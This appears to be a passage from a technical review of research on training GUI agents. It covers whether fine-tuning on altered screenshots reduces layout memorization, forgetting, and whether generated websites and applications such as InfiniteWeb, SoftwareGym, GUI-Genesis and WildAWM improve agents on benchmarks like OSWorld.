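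Their own detailed results barely support this. After one training pass, the model trained on altered pages lost 5.5 points on named targets at 70% zoom, and the one trained on real pages lost 5.8. On relational targets, both lost 5.4. The two models' flip rates on shuffled pages were the same for named targets and differed by 0.2 points for relational ones. Both models also had the same average score on unaltered pages, hitting 62.9% of targets.

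The same program altered the training and test pages, with the same zoom and the same method of shrinking text, so a model that had learned the program's artefacts should have improved on altered pages and perhaps declined on ordinary ones. Instead, the copy trained on zoomed pages lost slightly more from zooming than the untrained model did.

One result does fit the artefact explanation. The three-pass model had trained longest on shuffled pages, and shuffling lowered its score on named targets by 4.4 points, compared with 2.7 before training. But across the trained models, only one of the 24 significance tests on shuffled pages was positive, and the three-pass model had become worse overall.

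Artefacts can do more damage when an image-editing model redraws the whole screen. When Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on edited and imagined screenshots alone, its click accuracy on a set of difficult phone steps fell from 77.0% to 64.7%, and from 67.5% to 46.7% for the smallest third of the targets. A possible cause is that the editor preserves the layout only approximately, so a target may end up a few pixels from its recorded position, which matters little for a wide button but can make the training label wrong for a small icon. GUI-DR is less prone to this problem because it measures each target again after changing the page.

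### Forgetting

New training can also overwrite abilities the model already had. UI-TARS-1.5 had already been trained heavily on interface data, so it had many such abilities to lose. After training on the larger set, its accuracy on desktop software fell by about 6 points on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot with unaltered screens. This drop is consistent with forgetting, since the training pages all came from websites.

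After one pass, the model trained on real data had lost as much average accuracy as the one trained on altered pages, so the decline can occur without altered pages. Lee, Kim and colleagues saw far larger drops after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 unaltered examples. On ScreenSpot-Pro, their 3-billion-parameter model fell from 23.9% to 11.6% and their larger model from 29.0% to 25.9%.

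Forgetting is a good explanation for the three-pass model, but a poor one for the other five models. Those five kept nearly all their accuracy on unaltered pages and still did not become more robust, so something else must have prevented the improvement.

### Was there anything to repair?

The untrained model had hardly memorized any layouts, so training on altered screenshots had little to correct. Shuffling had lowered its score by only 2.7 points on named targets and 1.2 on relational ones, and smaller text hadn't lowered it at all. If training had removed every net loss, including the zoom loss, the model's average over the four versions of the pages would have risen by only about 1.7 points.

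However, there was some room for improvement that the average doesn't show. Shuffling turned 133 of the untrained model's hits into misses, and fixing those alone would have raised its score on shuffled pages by 8.5 points. There were also 5 to 6 points to recover at 70% zoom, but that loss may come from smaller targets and blurred text, which practice with new layouts might not help with.

Filtering the training data may have left the model with little to learn. UI-TARS-1.5 could probably already solve many of the examples that passed the teacher model's check, and SFT on such examples changes a model little. The model got most relational instructions wrong before training, so those should have offered more to learn, but it isn't clear how many of the training examples used them.

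Five of the six trained models have almost the same scores, whether they trained on shuffled pages, zoomed pages or real software. The lack of gain is therefore probably due to something these runs shared, such as the starting model, the small adapter or the SFT loss. Wang and colleagues also blame the training recipe more than the source of the data.

They tested only rank 8, on web pages, with a single model lineage. They claim that the default recipe didn't fix these failures, and they say explicitly that they don't claim training can't.

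### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, a higher rank or RL on pages where the buttons move. In a useful version, researchers could first induce layout memorization by fine-tuning a model on pages with every button in a fixed place until it clicked the old positions after a move. They would then train one copy of that model on pages with the buttons moved and another on the unaltered pages. The unaltered pages are the control that Wang and colleagues lacked, because their real-data mixture differed from the altered pages in software, instructions and much else.

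The experiment would train three copies of the model on each set of pages, one by SFT at rank 8, one by SFT at a high rank and one by RL. Each copy would get the same number of examples and its own tuned learning rate. If only the high-rank copy improved, capacity would be the main obstacle. If RL succeeded at the same rank where SFT failed, the loss would be a bigger obstacle than capacity. The cases where a trained copy still failed would help identify the other causes.

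| Where the trained model still fails | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Altered versions of its own training pages | Too few trainable weights, or too low a learning rate |
| New pages with familiar alterations | It memorized the training pages |
| Only pages with new alterations, such as 85% zoom | It learned the quirks of the training alterations |
| Ordinary pages that it handled before | Forgetting |

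The main measure should again be the share of clicks that land on the target's old position. The simulator in *GUI Exploration Lab* would suit a first version because it can move icons without changing their pictures or names.

The amount of compute is manageable if most runs use LoRA. Single-turn RL in that simulator took about 48 GPU-hours. Training all the weights with RL could take much more. In the *GuirlVG* comparison, each step took 28 seconds with LoRA and 749 seconds with full fine-tuning on the same six GPUs. At those speeds, 500 steps would take about four hours with LoRA and more than four days with full fine-tuning.

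## Do newly generated applications work better than altered copies of old ones?

Agents trained in newly generated applications have improved on real software, whereas UI-TARS-1.5-7B did not improve after training on GUI-DR's altered web pages. These results aren't directly comparable, because the agents in generated applications were trained with a different method, on whole tasks instead of single clicks, and were evaluated on different tests. Nobody has shown that these agents improved because the new applications varied in layout.

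An altered page keeps its text, its purpose and usually most of its structure, whereas a generated application can differ in all three. A generated application is also functional, so an agent can carry out a whole task in it and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm can reward the outcome. In 2026, code-writing models became good enough to build such applications in large numbers. *ScaleWoB* (2026), for example, treats building a training environment as a code-generation problem.

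### A website that starts from its tasks

*InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short description of a site, such as "online bookstore website", and a screenshot of a real page to guide the new site's style. Both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT-5 then builds a working site of about a dozen pages.

It begins with a specification, in which the model writes eight to ten tasks for the site, such as finding a laptop under $500 and buying it. The model then uses these tasks to determine what data the site must store (products, a cart, orders) and which functions its pages will share. Every page that adds something to the cart then calls the same function with the same inputs. Models that write each page separately often produce pages that don't work together.

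For the back end, the model creates the site's data, its code and a set of tests. For example, if the catalogue has products at $29.99 and $45, a search for items under $50 must return exactly those two. When a test fails, the model gets the error and tries to repair the code, for up to eight rounds. On a site selling industrial equipment, the function for booking a demonstration returned nothing, and one repair fixed it. Only 1.5% of sites still had a fault after eight rounds.

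The model takes colours, fonts, spacing and button styles from the reference screenshot, then plans each page's content blocks and layout grid. Zhang and colleagues use real screenshots because language models otherwise tend to produce sites that look alike. However, the positions of page elements may vary less than their style. Every site has a header with navigation links, so the main menu is probably at the top of nearly all of them.

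Finally, the model writes a program that checks whether an agent has succeeded. In a task to subscribe to a restaurant's newsletter, an agent earns 0.35 for submitting a valid address with the weekly specials selected, 0.30 if the stored record matches, and 0.35 if the site confirms the subscription. Partial credit makes attempts at the same task more likely to earn different rewards, which GRPO needs in order to learn. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B made four attempts at each of 4,000 tasks, its scores varied on 767 tasks with partial credit and on only 174 without it.

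Checking task success by only one route to the goal can make training less effective. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B by RL in simulated phone apps. The model completed 51.6% of test tasks when trained with a reward that accepted any successful route, but 41.1% when the reward required a reference route. InfiniteWeb's checks track particular steps, so some could also reject valid routes, although human reviewers found 95 of the 100 tasks they examined sound.

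### Better at finishing

Generating a site costs about $1.93. Zhang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on up to 600 tasks from generated sites, then tested it on OSWorld's desktop tasks and on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites.

| Training tasks | OSWorld | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| 200 | 27.3% | 25.3% |
| 400 | 29.7% | 27.3% |
| 600 | 31.4% | 28.7% |

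On OSWorld, the first 200 tasks added 2.8 points, the next 200 added 2.4 and the last 200 added 1.7. The standard deviations are about one point, so the decline in gains could be due to chance. The agent also improved from 6.4% to 10.3% on the phone benchmark MobileWorld.

To find out what the agent had learned, Zhang and colleagues looked at OSWorld tasks that the original model always failed and the trained model always solved. When told to switch the code editor VS Code to Arabic, the original model paged through the list of languages, didn't find Arabic and stopped after five steps, while the trained model tried other methods until one worked. When told to install Spotify, the original model stopped at the search results without clicking Install. In another task, the original model attached a file to an email correctly, then opened and closed the file picker until it ran out of steps.

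None of these failures looks like a click on a remembered position. After training, the model was more persistent, finished what it started and avoided loops. An agent could learn these useful skills even if every training site had the same layout.

Practice alone doesn't explain the gain, though. Zhang and colleagues also had the coding agent Claude Code, running GPT-5, build websites, and trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 600 tasks on those sites with the same settings. The model reached only 25.2% on OSWorld and fell to 5.1% on MobileWorld. Claude Code's sites were smaller, averaging 4.9 pages against 12.6. They also had less complete logic, more inconsistencies between pages, and less resemblance to the reference screenshots. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in results to data quality. This is plausible, but they didn't test how much the sites' appearance contributed.

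### Designs that have to differ

If generated applications all have similar layouts, training on more of them may do little to prevent memorization. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents may overfit to surface patterns when their training environments are too alike. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also write in *SoftwareGym* that repeated training on a fixed set of existing programs may encourage "application-specific overfitting". This could include memorizing menus and procedures as well as layouts.

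The system produces several designs with the same functions for each kind of program. Any two designs must differ in at least two of four respects: navigation, the arrangement of space, how users browse objects, and the placement of actions. For example, one text editor might have a toolbar along the top and a list of files on the left, while another has a command bar at the bottom and a grid of files.

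A second check turns each design into a tree of windows, panels and controls, leaving out text, colours and fonts. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are two such trees and $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree, the distance between the designs is

$$d_{ij} = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\mathrm{TED}(T_i,T_j)}{\max(|T_i|,|T_j|)}\right\}$$

where TED is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other. If the trees have 40 and 50 nodes and the change takes 30 edits, the distance is 0.6, which is the minimum the system accepts. When two designs are closer than that, it makes a new one.

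These controls produced much more varied designs than a simple request for ten different layouts. Jin and colleagues compared the two methods using the same functions and icons. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average distance between designs was 83.6 with the controls and 4.9 without them. In all twelve categories of software, the simple request produced at least one pair of designs with identical trees.

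The measure is limited for studying layout memorization because the tree records which panel contains each control, but not where the control appears on the screen. Two designs could be far apart on this measure and still both have Save at the top right.

Jin and colleagues built 182 desktop applications. In a sample of 20, each took an average of about $71 and four hours to build. An agent tested every application by mouse and keyboard and reported faults for repair, which raised the share of functions it could confirm worked from 54.9% to 91.5%. Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on recordings from these applications with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The tests used 244 OSWorld tasks and 120 tasks of their own, called SoftwareGym-Bench. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

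| Source of the recordings | OSWorld | SoftwareGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| SoftwareGym's applications | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| OSWorld's applications | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| Both, with twice as many recordings | 58.6% | 47.5% |

The model trained on SoftwareGym gained 15.6 points on OSWorld without any recordings from OSWorld's programs. But the model trained on those programs gained more, so an agent doesn't need newly generated software to improve on OSWorld. The second model may have benefited from memorized layouts, since it was tested in programs it had trained on. It led most in spreadsheets and presentations, while the SoftwareGym model was ahead in the Chrome browser and VS Code. Averaged over single attempts, the two were almost level, at 48.1% and 46.8%.

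The model trained on OSWorld's programs gained 20.1 points on OSWorld but only 7.5 on SoftwareGym-Bench. The model trained on SoftwareGym gained 14.2 points on SoftwareGym-Bench and 15.6 on OSWorld. One would expect this pattern if varied applications taught skills that transfer better. However, the two sets of recordings also covered different functions and tasks, and points may be harder to gain on one benchmark than on the other.

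Jin and colleagues didn't train an agent on the look-alike designs. An agent trained on them would make a good control, because both sets of designs have the same functions and could support the same tasks. Building all 120 look-alike designs would cost about $8,500, or $71 each.

### Rebuilt apps and simulated computers

Other systems generate environments for reasons that have little to do with layout. *GUI-Genesis* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds existing WeChat mini-apps, small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app, so that agents can train faster and receive more reliable rewards.

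An agent first attempts a task in the real mini-app. Even if it fails, its screenshots show a code-writing model what the app looks like and how its pages connect. The model then builds a small web version with only the functions needed for that task, some decoy items, and a program that calculates the reward from the app's data. If the task is to order a beef burger without onions, a burger with onions might earn half the reward. (In the paper's simplified formula, so does an empty cart, because it contains no onions.)

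Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B on recorded screens, then trained it with GRPO on 969 tasks. They tested it on 149 other tasks in live mini-apps, and people judged whether it succeeded.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.91% |
| RL in the real apps, with an AI judge | 40.94% |
| RL in the rebuilt apps, with an AI judge | 41.61% |
| RL in the rebuilt apps, with rewards from code | 42.28% |

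Cao and colleagues report relative gains of 14.54% over the starting model and 3.27% over RL in the real apps, which amount to 5.4 and 1.3 percentage points, or eight and two tasks. A two-task lead could easily be chance, but the rebuilt apps are still useful if training in them works about as well as training in the real ones, because each interaction takes a tenth of the time. The team attributes the lead to fewer network problems and more accurate rewards. Greater visual variety probably doesn't explain it, since each rebuilt app is meant to look like the original.

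Cao and colleagues also found that agents kept improving as the number of rebuilt apps rose from 240 to 480 and then 969. But each task has its own app, so the number of training tasks rose just as fast. They measured this improvement on rebuilt versions of the test tasks, not in the live apps.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) criticizes systems such as InfiniteWeb and GUI-Genesis for using artificial web pages, which differ from real software. That difference may limit how much an agent learns, but agents still improved on real programs.

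*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, a system that generates a fictional person and then adds several days of messages, files and records to that person's computer. In one task, an agent has to confirm an order in a chat, compare the specifications of surge protectors using a script, and put the best one in a shopping cart. Two of the products have identical specifications, so the agent must choose between them by their photographs. GPT-6 Astra solves only about 60% of the 341 pairs of environment and task.

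The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-4B, first with SFT on 100 recordings of a stronger model, GLM-5.2, and then with GRPO on 208 other tasks. Across eight outside benchmarks covering websites, personal assistants and general computer use, the larger model's average rose from 42.8% to 53.4% and the smaller one's from 21.8% to 30.0%. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, the larger model went from 33.2% to 49.2% and the smaller one from 18.2% to 22.5%.

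These are broad gains, but WildAWM varies the contents of the computer much more than the arrangement of its screens. Its websites are copies of 15 real ones, and a typical task uses only one of them. The agents can also run commands and call software tools. An agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script doesn't have to find any buttons, so a higher score on OSWorld-Verified doesn't necessarily mean it has become better at finding them. The agents learned, among other things, to switch between clicking, commands and tools more often, as GLM-5.2 does. Without the 100 recordings, RL raised the larger model's average to only 48.1%.

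### More variety or more practice?

None of the papers on these four systems compares agents trained on the same tasks and amount of data, with only the appearance or structure of the applications changed. Their comparisons involve other changes.

| Comparison between trained agents | What differs |
|---|---|
| InfiniteWeb's sites or Claude Code's | Appearance, number of pages, and how complete and consistent the sites are |
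| SoftwareGym's applications or OSWorld's | Layout, functions and tasks |
| GUI-Genesis's rebuilt apps or the real ones | Speed, reliability and source of the reward, with a similar layout |
| WildAWM with or without parts of its method | Quality checks on the tasks, the reward, or the initial SFT |

The closest experiment is in *CUA-Gym*, where Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to build imitations of 94 web applications. To test whether variety helps, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on successful recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.6. One version was trained on 10 applications with 300 recordings each, and another on 80 applications with about 38 each, so both had around 3,000 recordings. The version with 80 applications did better on OSWorld-Verified, an improvement the paper calls "modest". Doubling the recordings to 6,000 across the same 80 applications brought a substantially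 larger gain.

This suggests that variety helps a little when the amount of data stays the same. But new applications also bring new functions and tasks, so the improvement may have nothing to do with layout. *CUA-Gym* goes further and concludes that more recordings can't replace more applications, but the researchers didn't train the model needed to support that, one trained on 6,000 recordings from the original 10 applications.

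Changing an environment can even help for reasons unrelated to variety or practice. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* used simulated phone apps and removed functions that a task didn't need, such as the stopwatch when the task was to set an alarm. Success in the complete apps rose from 51.6% to 56.1%, but the whole gain came from tasks whose training apps hadn't changed.

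The researchers traced this to the RL algorithm, which gave longer attempts more weight. In the complete apps, some of the long attempts succeeded after detours through unnecessary functions. Training reinforced these detours, and the agent then got stuck in loops on tasks it had previously solved. When a follow-up experiment weighted all attempts equally, agents trained in the complete apps did better than those trained in the reduced ones. A comparison of layouts would therefore have to check whether the new layouts also changed the length of the agent's attempts.

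### No button has to move

The outside benchmarks don't necessarily move any element between training and testing, or between two tests of the same agent. OSWorld shows each program in its usual arrangement. Online-Mind2Web uses live websites, which do get redesigned, but it doesn't compare an agent's performance before and after a redesign. An agent could therefore memorize the layout of every training application and still score higher on these benchmarks by learning steps such as clicking Install after finding the right program.

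The results do show that agents trained in many generated applications can also improve in other software. Ishmam and Marino's agents often got worse on other versions of a website after training on only one. In contrast, the agents trained with InfiniteWeb, SoftwareGym, GUI-Genesis and WildAWM all did better, on average, in software outside their training set, so any harm from memorizing layouts was smaller than the benefit from the rest of the training.

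*How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* comes closest to testing moved elements, in an experiment with lists. The researchers removed records unrelated to the task, such as alarms, from some of the training apps, which can move the record an agent needs further up the list. They then tested the agents with the full lists. On types of task they had practised, agents trained with shortened lists solved 180 to 188 of 396 test cases, compared with 198 for an agent trained with full lists. On unfamiliar types of task they did about as well, solving 38 to 43 of 69 cases, compared with 42 for the agent trained with full lists.

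These failures, mainly on tasks the agent had practised, could mean that it had memorized where to click in a short list, or that it had never needed to scroll or choose among many similar records. The success rates don't show which explanation is right.
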